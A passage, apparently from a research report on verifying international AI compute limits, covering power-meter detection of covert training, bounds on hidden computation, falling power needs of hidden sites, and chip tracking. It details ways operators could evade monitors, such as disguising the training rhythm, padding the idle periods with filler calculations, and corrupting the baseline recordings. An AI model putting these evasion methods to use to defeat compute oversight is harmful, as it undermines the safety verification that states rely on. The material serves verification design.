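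The classifier had trouble detecting this disguise because it summarised the whole five seconds, and the update took up only about 1 percent of that time. The researchers added a rule that searches each recording for a single short, deep dip with the right mix of frequencies, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms among their own ordinary recordings, but it could still add some elsewhere.

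Some evidence suggests that the method transfers poorly. Kimpson rebuilt two of the classifiers from the published recordings and tried them on new ones. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of a server reading prompts as training. The version trained without disguises made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but it completely missed one of the three shared-chip runs. The comparison is rough because the rebuilt method was less accurate than the original on the original data (91 percent against 97). Still, a verifier cannot infer from 97 percent accuracy on one collection of recordings how often unfamiliar but permitted work will cause an alarm.

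### Following a rhythm that drifts

Monitoring each chip individually during a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 probes. A single meter on the site's power supply would be far simpler, but it would record only the building's combined power use. In the simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, one large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90 percent of the computing load, and eight smaller training jobs make up the rest.

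A test that looks for a strong cycle in power draw at one fixed frequency can miss training, because training steps don't always take the same time. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. A cycle that starts at 1 Hz might be at 0.9 Hz a minute later. Over a long recording, this drift spreads the cycle's energy across many frequencies, so none stands out. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 59 percent when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23 percent when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

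The study's alternative follows the cycle as it moves:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is 0 for a typical frequency and 2.3 for one ten times as strong. Because every frame has its own median, a general rise in power does not look like a rhythm.
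4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that together they form the path with the highest score. The path earns L in every frame and loses one point for each place it moves up or down the list of frequencies.
5. Report training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1 percent of recordings without the large training run exceed.

The score is:

score = (sum of L along the path − number of places moved) ÷ number of frames

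A slowly drifting cycle scores well because the path can follow it with little penalty. Random bursts of inference also produce strong frequencies, but these jump around, so the penalty for following them cancels most of the gain. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

There are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to check one by one, so the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path to each frequency in each frame. The best path to 1 Hz in frame 20, for instance, must extend one of the 23 best paths from frame 19, so the computer can discard all the others. Researchers already use this method to follow the sound of ships and to search for gravitational waves.

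The tracker detected every run when the frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift in the study. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second, which is a modest requirement for a dedicated instrument. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32 percent because the high and low parts of a once-a-second cycle cancel out.

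Some real runs, including the three that Parshall studied, pulse too slowly for the tracker to detect at its current settings. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

### What hiding from the tracker costs

Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated eight ways to disguise the rhythm, at 46 settings in total, and the tracker caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. The only disguise that hid most of the five-minute recordings made the amount of work vary greatly from one step to the next. Two versions of this disguise hid 55 and 73 percent of recordings without slowing the chips.

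This disguise makes the model learn less from the same computation. A step that uses more data gives a more accurate update, but with diminishing returns:

progress per step = B ÷ (B + N)

Here B is the amount of data in the step, counted in small batches, and N is a constant for the model and data, measured at about 14. Progress is a fraction of what a step with unlimited data would achieve. A normal step of 8 batches achieves 36 percent and an oversized step of 64 achieves 82 percent, so the larger step uses eight times the computation for 2.3 times the progress.

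To measure the total extra computation, they trained a very small language model, with 30 million weights, with and without the disguise. Reaching the same result took 267 percent more computation with one version of the disguise and 93 percent more with the other, which also hid more recordings. Better tuning reduced the 93 percent to 81 percent.

The study calls this expensive, and a company might agree, but a state might not. If the methods slowed training of a large model by the same factors, a run that normally takes 100 days would take 193 days with the faster version and 367 with the other. Both are within the two years that Parshall allows for a slow run.

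Time also gives the verifier more chances to catch the run. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, and the study combines their scores into a running total. For each recording, the verifier calculates p, the share of recordings from innocent sites that score at least as high, and converts it into a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A middling recording (p = 0.5) has a weight of 0.7 and lowers the product. A recording that outscores all 5,000 innocent examples has a weight of about 35, so two of these at the start would trigger an alarm. The average weight at an innocent site is at most 1, so if the recordings are independent, the chance that such a site ever triggers an alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

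With this method, the verifier took at most six hours to catch every run that used the higher-overhead disguise. Of the runs that used the lower-overhead one, it caught 44 percent within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Waiting longer would not catch all the rest, because the product showed no tendency to grow in 25 of the 200 simulated runs. About one run in eight could therefore escape this test indefinitely.

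### Innocent rhythms and innocent silence

The tracker detects any repeating schedule, whether or not training causes it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that were not training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a cycle in power-control equipment. They tested classifiers that used the tracker's score or other features of the power trace, and every classifier labelled at least 97 percent of each load as training. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the inference case is realistic. A verifier could keep a list of known cycles at each site, but an operator who learned the list could run its training at one of those frequencies.

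An honest site's power use might also show no rhythm. Large power swings can damage power station equipment, so utilities have begun to limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, allows a site's power to vary by no more than 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A job that swung between 7 and 35 MW would probably break that limit. *EasyRider* describes equipment that stores energy in each rack and spreads a sudden drop in power over tens of seconds.

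The October simulation did not include energy stores large enough to flatten the load completely. The paper proposes placing a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the racks, the verifier also needs access to the racks.

Moving the meter would not help if software keeps the chips busy during the pauses. The program that Choukse and colleagues tested does this with filler calculations and slowed training by less than 5 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method on real training jobs. In the October simulation, filling the pauses never defeated the tracker, but the simulation did not model these programs. If these programs remove the rhythm, hiding training would add far less overhead than the 81 to 267 percent the study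 measured.

The main reason for caution about all these figures is that they come from a simulation. Its model of training follows published measurements, but the researchers devised its model of inference themselves and did not compare it with real recordings. They plan to repeat the work with a meter on a real cluster.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson's November study avoids defining what training looks like. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip doing it. A program learns from those recordings and scores every later five-second stretch for how unusual it is. The verifier uses further recordings of declared work to set the threshold for a suspicious score. If three of five successive stretches exceed that threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

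The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. On the test day, training alternated with declared text generation in 188 hidden episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although it had been given no examples of training.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of that time was idle, and less than half an hour was text generation, so the true rate for inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one per 8.8 hours would be too many on a large site. A verifier monitoring 29,000 chips separately would get about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so it would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

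The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of declared work. If they leave out a legal activity, the monitor usually fails obviously. When Kimpson removed idle time and prompt reading from the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice this and could correct it.

Corrupted recordings are more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor may learn to accept training as normal, or the inspectors may set the alarm threshold too high. The monitor can then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, recordings of idle time were used to choose the threshold but not to teach the monitor what was normal. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and showed no sign of a problem during declared work.

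Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training while it measures. This test exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But a monitor can pass the test and still miss hidden training. When the recordings used to set another monitor's threshold included a small amount of training, it missed a well-hidden run but still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need to be sure that only the declared work is running while they make these recordings. They also need to record several sessions, because with recordings from only one, the program flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days.

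An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, because the monitor reacted just as strongly to work unrelated to AI. Inspectors would have to find out what the chip did, and the operator might have an innocent explanation. The study also used one small model on one chip, while a commercial site might have to declare and record hundreds of activities.

### Meters without a chip register

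Off-chip meters have a clear advantage if more companies start supplying AI chips. They measure electricity, so in principle they work whoever made the chips, and the training rhythm comes from the way many chips share a job. There is still no evidence for other makers' chips, because the four studies used only Nvidia hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised undisguised training on Nvidia chip models it had not learned from, with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. The rhythm would disappear if chips stopped waiting for one another, but Choukse and colleagues note that methods that allow this have so far made training less accurate or less reliable.

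Even the best-disguised training runs in the simulation usually set off an alarm within a day, which is early enough to stop a long run.

These meters would work best for verifying a ban on all training at an inference site. Most proposed agreements allow training below a threshold, and a rhythm in power draw shows that training is happening but not how large the run will become. A meter also records total energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that this measurement only weakly limits how much computation a deceptive operator can hide.

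Off-chip meters could therefore replace on-chip readings that states no longer trust, provided the operator lets inspectors install and protect them. The meters cannot reveal unknown sites or replace a count of chips.

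## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

To enforce a compute threshold at a site where training is allowed, a verifier needs to know how much computation the operator has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much extra work an operator could hide from a verifier who measures the energy a chip uses.

### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

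Their calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power use:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Suppose a chip's overhead, the power it draws even when it isn't calculating, is 80 W and the meter reads 280 W. The other 200 W is enough for 100 trillion operations a second if each takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 200 trillion if each takes 1, so the same reading is consistent with both rates.

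The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy each time a bit in its circuits flips between 0 and 1. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers involves more circuitry than arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and on Nvidia's A100 chip the choice of number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Using different data changed it by a factor of 1.9, since multiplying zeros, for example, flips very few bits. Moving the data to more distant memory added only 4 percent.

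Voltage is the other influence. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham could not control the clock, so they used the physics of chips to estimate the effect of voltage as a factor of 1.5.

Other experiments give similar figures. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that an A100 drew 67 percent more power when multiplying random numbers than fixed values, although it worked 4 percent more slowly. Bhalachandra and colleagues, who ran that experiment, suggest in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) that the random numbers caused more bit flips. On voltage, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that limiting an A100 to 150 W instead of 250 W cut the energy used for inference by about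 a third, also a factor of 1.5.

The operator chooses the format, the data and the clock speed, and a meter outside the chip records none of them.

### Two limits on hidden work

The operator declares how much work the machine did, and the verifier wants to know how much more it could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham define beta as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the machine's declared capacity. That capacity is the number of operations the machine could do in the declared number format if it ran at full speed the whole time. They assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work ran.

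Energy sets one limit. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the machine used more energy than an honest operator could have used. An honest operator might happen to process energy-hungry data while the overhead is high. A cheating operator can do the same declared work on cheap data, keep the overhead low, and spend the energy saved on hidden work:

hidden operations = (possible saving on declared work + possible saving on overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

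If h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, dividing by the capacity gives:

energy limit = s × h + b

s = (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ energy per hidden operation

b = range of overhead power ÷ (energy per hidden operation × peak declared speed)

This limit rises with h, because more declared work gives the operator more energy to save.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work leaves at most a share 1 − h of the time free. If the hidden work uses a format that runs g times as fast as the declared one, then:

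spare-capacity limit = g × (1 − h)

An operator needs both energy and time to do hidden work, so beta is the smaller of the two limits. One limit rises with h and the other falls, so the operator can hide the most where they are equal. Setting s × h + b equal to g × (1 − h) gives:

h = (g − b) ÷ (s + g)

beta = g × (s + b) ÷ (s + g)

### The A100 case

Three experiments supplied the numbers. In the first, the researchers timed matrix multiplications, whose operation count they could calculate exactly, and varied the format, the data and the memory location. In 16-bit arithmetic, the declared format in this example, each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. (Using this range assumes that the verifier has confirmed the format. Across all formats, the range was 0.79 to 19.5 pJ.)

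They then measured idle power in 25 short recordings. It ranged from 62.9 W on a cold card to 96.2 W just after heavy work, a difference of 33.3 W. Allowing for 5 percent meter error increased the difference to 41.2 W.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers filled 30 percent of a 10-second period with declared work and added increasing amounts of 8-bit multiplication by zeros. Energy use rose linearly with the amount of hidden work, and each hidden operation added at least 0.51 pJ. This is less than the energy per operation for any of the declared workloads, partly because the chip was already drawing its overhead power.

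An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice as many 8-bit ones, so g is 2. The rest follows:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.26

beta = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The table gives both limits for different amounts of declared work.

| Share of capacity used by declared work | Energy limit | Spare-capacity limit | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
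| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

Beta can exceed one because hidden work can use the faster 8-bit format. In the worst case, declared work takes 42 percent of the time. In the remaining 58 percent, the machine could do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations over the whole period.

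If the declared work uses more than 42 percent of capacity, the meter rules out no more hidden computation than the spare-capacity limit, which the verifier can calculate from the declaration and the chip's specifications alone. The meter helps most when the operator says the machine is nearly idle, because heavy hidden work would then push energy use far above what the declared work needs.

### What a cheating run achieved

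The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared and hidden work both use as little energy as possible and that overhead is at its lowest, a combination that may be impossible in practice. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore also tested cheating directly, by comparing an honest run on data that takes more energy to process with a run that did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less, and added hidden 8-bit work. In one comparison, the honest runs averaged 1,291 joules and the cheating runs 1,279, so the energy readings gave no reason to suspect cheating.

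The largest hidden load that passed was 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity, when declared work used about 22 percent. The formula allows a hidden load of 72 percent at that level of declared work. One reason for the gap is that the formula assumes 8-bit programs run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but they ran only 1.25 times as fast. With the measured speeds, the formula's worst case falls from 116 percent to 91 percent.

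The true worst-case beta for this chip should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16 at the clock speeds tested. But neither figure measures how much useful work an operator could hide. The hidden operations in the cheating runs used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, which computes nothing. When the researchers hid a layer of a real language model processing real text in 8-bit arithmetic, each operation used at least 2.53 pJ. Replacing 0.51 pJ with 2.53 pJ in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers beta from 1.16 to about 0.40.

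### Rerunning the declared work

A verifier can learn more by repeating some of the declared work on its own computers. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest picking a random pair of successive saved copies of the model and checking that the declared program and data turn the first into the second. For inference, the verifier would rerun a random sample of prompts. These checks would help confirm that the declared work ran, which the calculation of beta assumes.

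Network traffic provides another way to confirm an operator's declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores digital fingerprints and timestamps for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints.

Rerunning also lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work needs, so the operator can no longer do low-energy work while the verifier allows for high-energy work. If the verifier's measurement is within 0.05 pJ per operation of the true energy use, beta falls from 1.16 to 0.34. The 0.05 pJ margin is an assumption, and a margin of 0.2 pJ would give a beta of 0.54. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2 to 3 percent, but nobody has tested how well they transfer between different chips. If many companies supplied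 AI chips, the verifier would probably need matching hardware from each of them.

The verifier must also know the clock speed of the original run. Otherwise, the operator could have run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did, and beta stays at about 1. The chip could report its own clock speed, but that would be the chip-level evidence the meter was meant to replace. The site could lock the clocks, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham, none of these methods is ready for use.

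An operator might also cheat by declaring a program padded with useless calculations that it never carried out. The verifier's rerun would include these calculations and overestimate the energy that the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the code for unused calculations, but they expect this to be harder than catching work that the operator has declared twice.

Honest declarations can also be misleading, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP in which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The meter records the energy used for all of these operations, so a verifier has to count the repeats too.

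### How far the bound could fall

Kimpson, Baker and Graham reach their lowest main figure, 0.059, by also assuming that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers they tested, and that the chip is in use throughout, so its overhead can't be as low as a cold card's.

The table shows the effect of each step. The last column applies the A100 results to 10,000 H100s over 100 days. It is only a rough guide, because the study gives no bound for H100s or for a whole site.

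| What the verifier knows or assumes, added step by step | Beta | Hidden operations the meter could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | 1.16 | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| Declared work rerun under known conditions, including clock speed | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs as much as the language-model layers | 0.071 | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| Chip in use throughout | 0.059 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

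Even in the best case, a site could hide five times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The meter could enforce Al Ramiah's ban at 10^25 FLOP for about 200 days, after which the hidden computation could exceed the limit. For a ban at 10^27 FLOP, a meter is hardly necessary at a site of this size, since the whole site could not do that much computation in 100 days.

The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about what the operator is hiding. The verifier cannot check this assumption directly. A different assumption is that hidden training would use 16-bit arithmetic, because training a leading model in 8-bit integers is impractical. That would lower the starting figure from 1.16 to 0.66 and the figure after rerunning from 0.34 to 0.23.

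Measuring the overhead directly would be a more reliable improvement. The overhead accounts for about 70 percent of the final 0.059, and a trusted reading of it would reduce beta to 0.030.

### One chip model and its own energy counter

All these measurements come from A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also support 4-bit and 6-bit number formats (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*). If a hidden format ran four times as fast as the declared one and nothing else changed, the formula would give a beta of 1.56.

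The researchers also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, although a verifier would use an external meter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so the 5 percent allowance comes from its documentation for much older chips. *PowerSensor3* (2025) cites a study of more than 70 GPUs that found severe over- and underestimates of energy in Nvidia's built-in power readings. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) describes a comparison with an external meter in which the error reached 73 percent, though that meter measured the whole computer.

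A counter that always read, say, 10 percent too high would not change beta, because the error would cancel out of both s and b, but an error that depended on the type of work would change it. An external meter would add uncertainty because it would also record cooling and power-supply losses, which widen the range of possible overhead.

The 1.16 figure is probably too low because the main measurements did not control clock speed. The clock stayed within about 3 percent of its average, but an operator could save more energy by running it much slower. Even then, beta on an A100 could not exceed 2, the spare-capacity limit for a machine with no declared work.

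A whole site is even harder to check, because the operator can divide declared and hidden work unevenly among thousands of chips. The verifier would also need to know the number and type of chips at the site, since beta is a share of their capacity. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site even if nobody had tracked them from the factory.

### Recognising a pattern and measuring a total

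These weak results are consistent with the success of meters at recognising training. The tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* depends on the timing of the power swings, not their absolute size. If every operation used twice as much energy, the swings would double in size but keep the same timing, while an estimate of total computation would be wrong by a factor of two.

The calculation of beta uses total energy and ignores timing, so it covers hidden work of any kind. Much of the hidden training it allows for would probably have a rhythm that the tracker could detect. Hidden inference might not have one, and Baker and colleagues point out that it can matter to an agreement because developers increasingly use models to generate training data for other models.

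Baker and colleagues also suggest using power patterns to account for a chip's time. The verifier would count the hours each chip was active and accept only those whose power pattern matched declared work that the verifier had checked. This method avoids estimating the energy per operation. However, Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether an operator could fit the declared work into fewer hours without changing its power pattern.

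Power patterns are least useful when the operator has declared a training run and is secretly making it larger, because the verifier already expects to see a training pattern. In the A100 measurements, the same amount of energy could run nearly twice as many 16-bit operations on some data as on other data, so the verifier would have to rerun parts of the training to check that it stayed below its threshold.

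## How falling power needs shrink the sites that must be found

Satellite imagery good enough to identify a 10 MW data centre today should still be good enough in 2029, but by then a much smaller site may be able to train a model that needs 40 MW now. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, newer chips do more computation per watt, and operators are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

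Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these trends affect an agreement differently. Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model, so states must keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability. Better chips don't change the threshold, but they let a violator reach it in a smaller building.

### How fast training needs less computation

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. Recent estimates vary even more widely:

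- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6-fold, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Barnett's institute, finds 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.
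- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold for models of a fixed size with a fixed amount of data.

The calculation by Ho and colleagues helps to explain the spread. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score and assumed that:

capability score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by this factor:

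yearly gain = e^(Δb ÷ k)

With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the gain is about 6. But the value of k comes from only three families of four Llama models each, and a small change in k changes the gain a lot. One family alone gives a gain of 4, and another gives 20.

MIRI's estimate is the most relevant to a hidden site because it measures the least computation any model has needed to match a capability that others reached earlier, which is what a violator might try to do. The violator could copy published methods or train on a stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example of the second approach, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. However, Epoch AI warns that estimates like MIRI's often rest on a handful of models.

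An agreement might slow this progress just by limiting the size of training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small runs they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the remainder to improvements that save more computation in larger runs. If they are right, part of the measured progress happened because companies trained ever larger models, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. But their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the strictest proposed limit. Epoch AI also notes that models recently kept improving for a year without much growth in training computation, probably, it thinks, because of better data.

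### How much computation fits into 10 MW

Leading chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. Other figures on the same page imply slightly slower gains, with a doubling time of 2.7 years equal to 29 percent a year and the threefold improvement from Nvidia's A100 (2020) to its B200 (2024) equal to 32 percent a year. Some of the past decade's computing gains came from shorter number formats, which Epoch AI thinks can't get much shorter.

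The change is faster at Google's Omaha site, where computing power per megawatt would rise about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Each 10 MW, roughly the power of the smallest site detectable in satellite images, would then support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 8,400 now.

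These averages mix old and new chips, and a violator equipping a new site could get more computing power per megawatt. The building that opened in June 2026 has about 14,000 H100-equivalents per 10 MW, and the fifth building should have about 51,000.

The Omaha projection could be too high, since construction of the fourth and fifth buildings had not begun in May 2026. The gain for training in 16-bit arithmetic may also be smaller, because H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed.

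### A 40 MW site over three years

Suppose that a certain capability needs a 40 MW site today, which is enough for slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If training methods improve 3-fold a year, the bottom of Barnett's range, and chips improve 1.6-fold, as projected at Omaha, the power needed falls by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 each year:

power after t years = 40 MW ÷ 4.8^t

The capability would need about 8 MW after one year, 1.7 MW after two and 0.4 MW after three. Its power need would drop below the 10 MW floor in less than 11 months. After two years, the site could use the kind of cooling equipment found on a hospital.

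The next table uses the lower figure of 1.4-fold for chips and varies the gain from better methods.

| Yearly gain from better methods | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 MW | 20 MW | 15 MW | 4 years |
| 1.6-fold | 18 MW | 8 MW | 3.6 MW | 21 months |
| 3-fold | 9.5 MW | 2.3 MW | 0.5 MW | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 2.9 MW | 0.2 MW | 15 kW | 6 months |
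| 60-fold | 0.5 MW | 6 kW | 0.07 kW | 4 months |

The highest rate is not believable over three years, because it would bring the site down to 0.07 kW, a small fraction of what one AI chip draws. But even the modest rates bring the site below the floor within two years. Satellites would remain useful for longer only in the first row, where methods stop improving.

States could try to get closer to that first row by restricting AI research. Barnett thinks they would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, and notes that few people can currently advance the leading models. Such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

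The table also assumes that the whole run happens at one site. Barnett considers training spread across small, unmonitored clusters to be one of the main ways to evade a threshold, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in this technique to let many data centres act as one.

Power meters at declared sites would also lose value over time, even if they worked perfectly. In the most favourable case from the A100 measurements, a meter on 10,000 H100s could miss about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a twentieth of a 10^26 FLOP run. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need less than that missed amount within three years.

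### Why the largest projects stay visible

The leading developers have used their efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save power. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million by January 2028.

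The record for a single site's power capacity has also been rising, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. The difference implies that efficiency rose about 1.4-fold a year. If the power trend continues, the largest site will draw about five times as much power in two years, while the power needed by the site in the example will fall from 40 MW to less than 2 MW.

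Whether this growth helps a verifier depends on the agreement's purpose. Satellite images should remain useful if states want to know what the leading developers are building. Epoch AI's map suits this aim because it generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 MW. But to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed capability, the verifier has to find the smallest site that would be enough, regardless of how large the largest sites become.

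The proposed bans on training have the second aim. They would also end the growth that keeps the leading projects visible, at least among states that complied. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few big data centres while such runs are legal, but expect violations of a ban to be covert.

Watching the largest projects can still give states some warning. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at a site drawing 1 GW. At the rates in the worked example, a violator could reproduce it with less than 10 MW about three years later. If chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the delay would be nearly six years if methods improved 1.6-fold a year, and less than two years if they improved 10-fold a year. States could use this delay to agree on stronger checks, provided they recognised the danger when the capability first appeared.

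Some capabilities may also continue to require large sites. Many recent models perform better when they run for longer on a problem. Barnett suggests that if a model is dangerous only with a great deal of this extra computation, it might have to run on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

### Whether chip records weaken as fast

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking can work for clusters of any size. Factory records can list every chip individually, whether it goes into a cluster of 100 or 100,000. A satellite can find only sites large enough to look unusual, so they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computation needed for a violation falls.

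The argument about the method is sound, but the records would have to become much more accurate. At 1.2 kW per chip, the 40 MW site holds about 33,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so the number of chips needed in the example would fall as fast as the power, to about 300 of the newest chips after three years. Ten thousand chips missing from a register would be too few for the run today but enough for many such runs three years later. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that diverting chips, for instance during transport, becomes easier when a violator needs fewer of them. They also expect enforcement to cost more as more groups become able to break the agreement.

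Chip records can also stop hidden sites from getting better hardware. A violator left with old chips would benefit only from better methods. The site in the example would then need 13 MW after one year, 4.4 MW after two and 1.5 MW after three, instead of 8, 1.7 and 0.4 MW. Tracking new chips would therefore give satellites and inspectors more time to find hidden sites.

Chips that are already missing are a more serious weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument covers only new production, and they treat finding existing hidden chips as part of the search for sites. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for about 20 runs like the one in the example. If methods improved 3-fold a year, the same chips would be enough for more than 500 runs after three years,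 even if smuggling had stopped. Investigators could probably trace some of these chips, but the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the number of chips needed for one run.

Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis. These cards are much harder to track than AI chips because so many people own them. Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

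Controls on chip factories would weaken too, because a small secret factory making less advanced chips might be enough once a violation needed less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so they still think the search for data centres would fail first. But if many countries openly made AI chips without tracking them, violators could buy each new generation, and the power needed at hidden sites would again fall at the faster rate.

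## Estimating training computation from what a finished model can do

A verifier who misses a hidden site may still get to test the model trained there. If the model scored far higher than anyone could achieve with the permitted computation, the score would be evidence of a violation, whoever made the chips. Scores rise with training computation, but estimating FLOP from a score is much less reliable, because computation is only one of several things that raise scores.

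### From computation to a test score

Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares benchmark scores with estimates of training computation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computation. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise was about 17 points, but the trend was much noisier.

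No score can pass 100 percent, so the rise has to flatten. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain the shape of the curve with a simple model, in which an answer is right only if every token in it (a word or part of a word) is right:

accuracy = e^(−L × T)

L = A ÷ C^α

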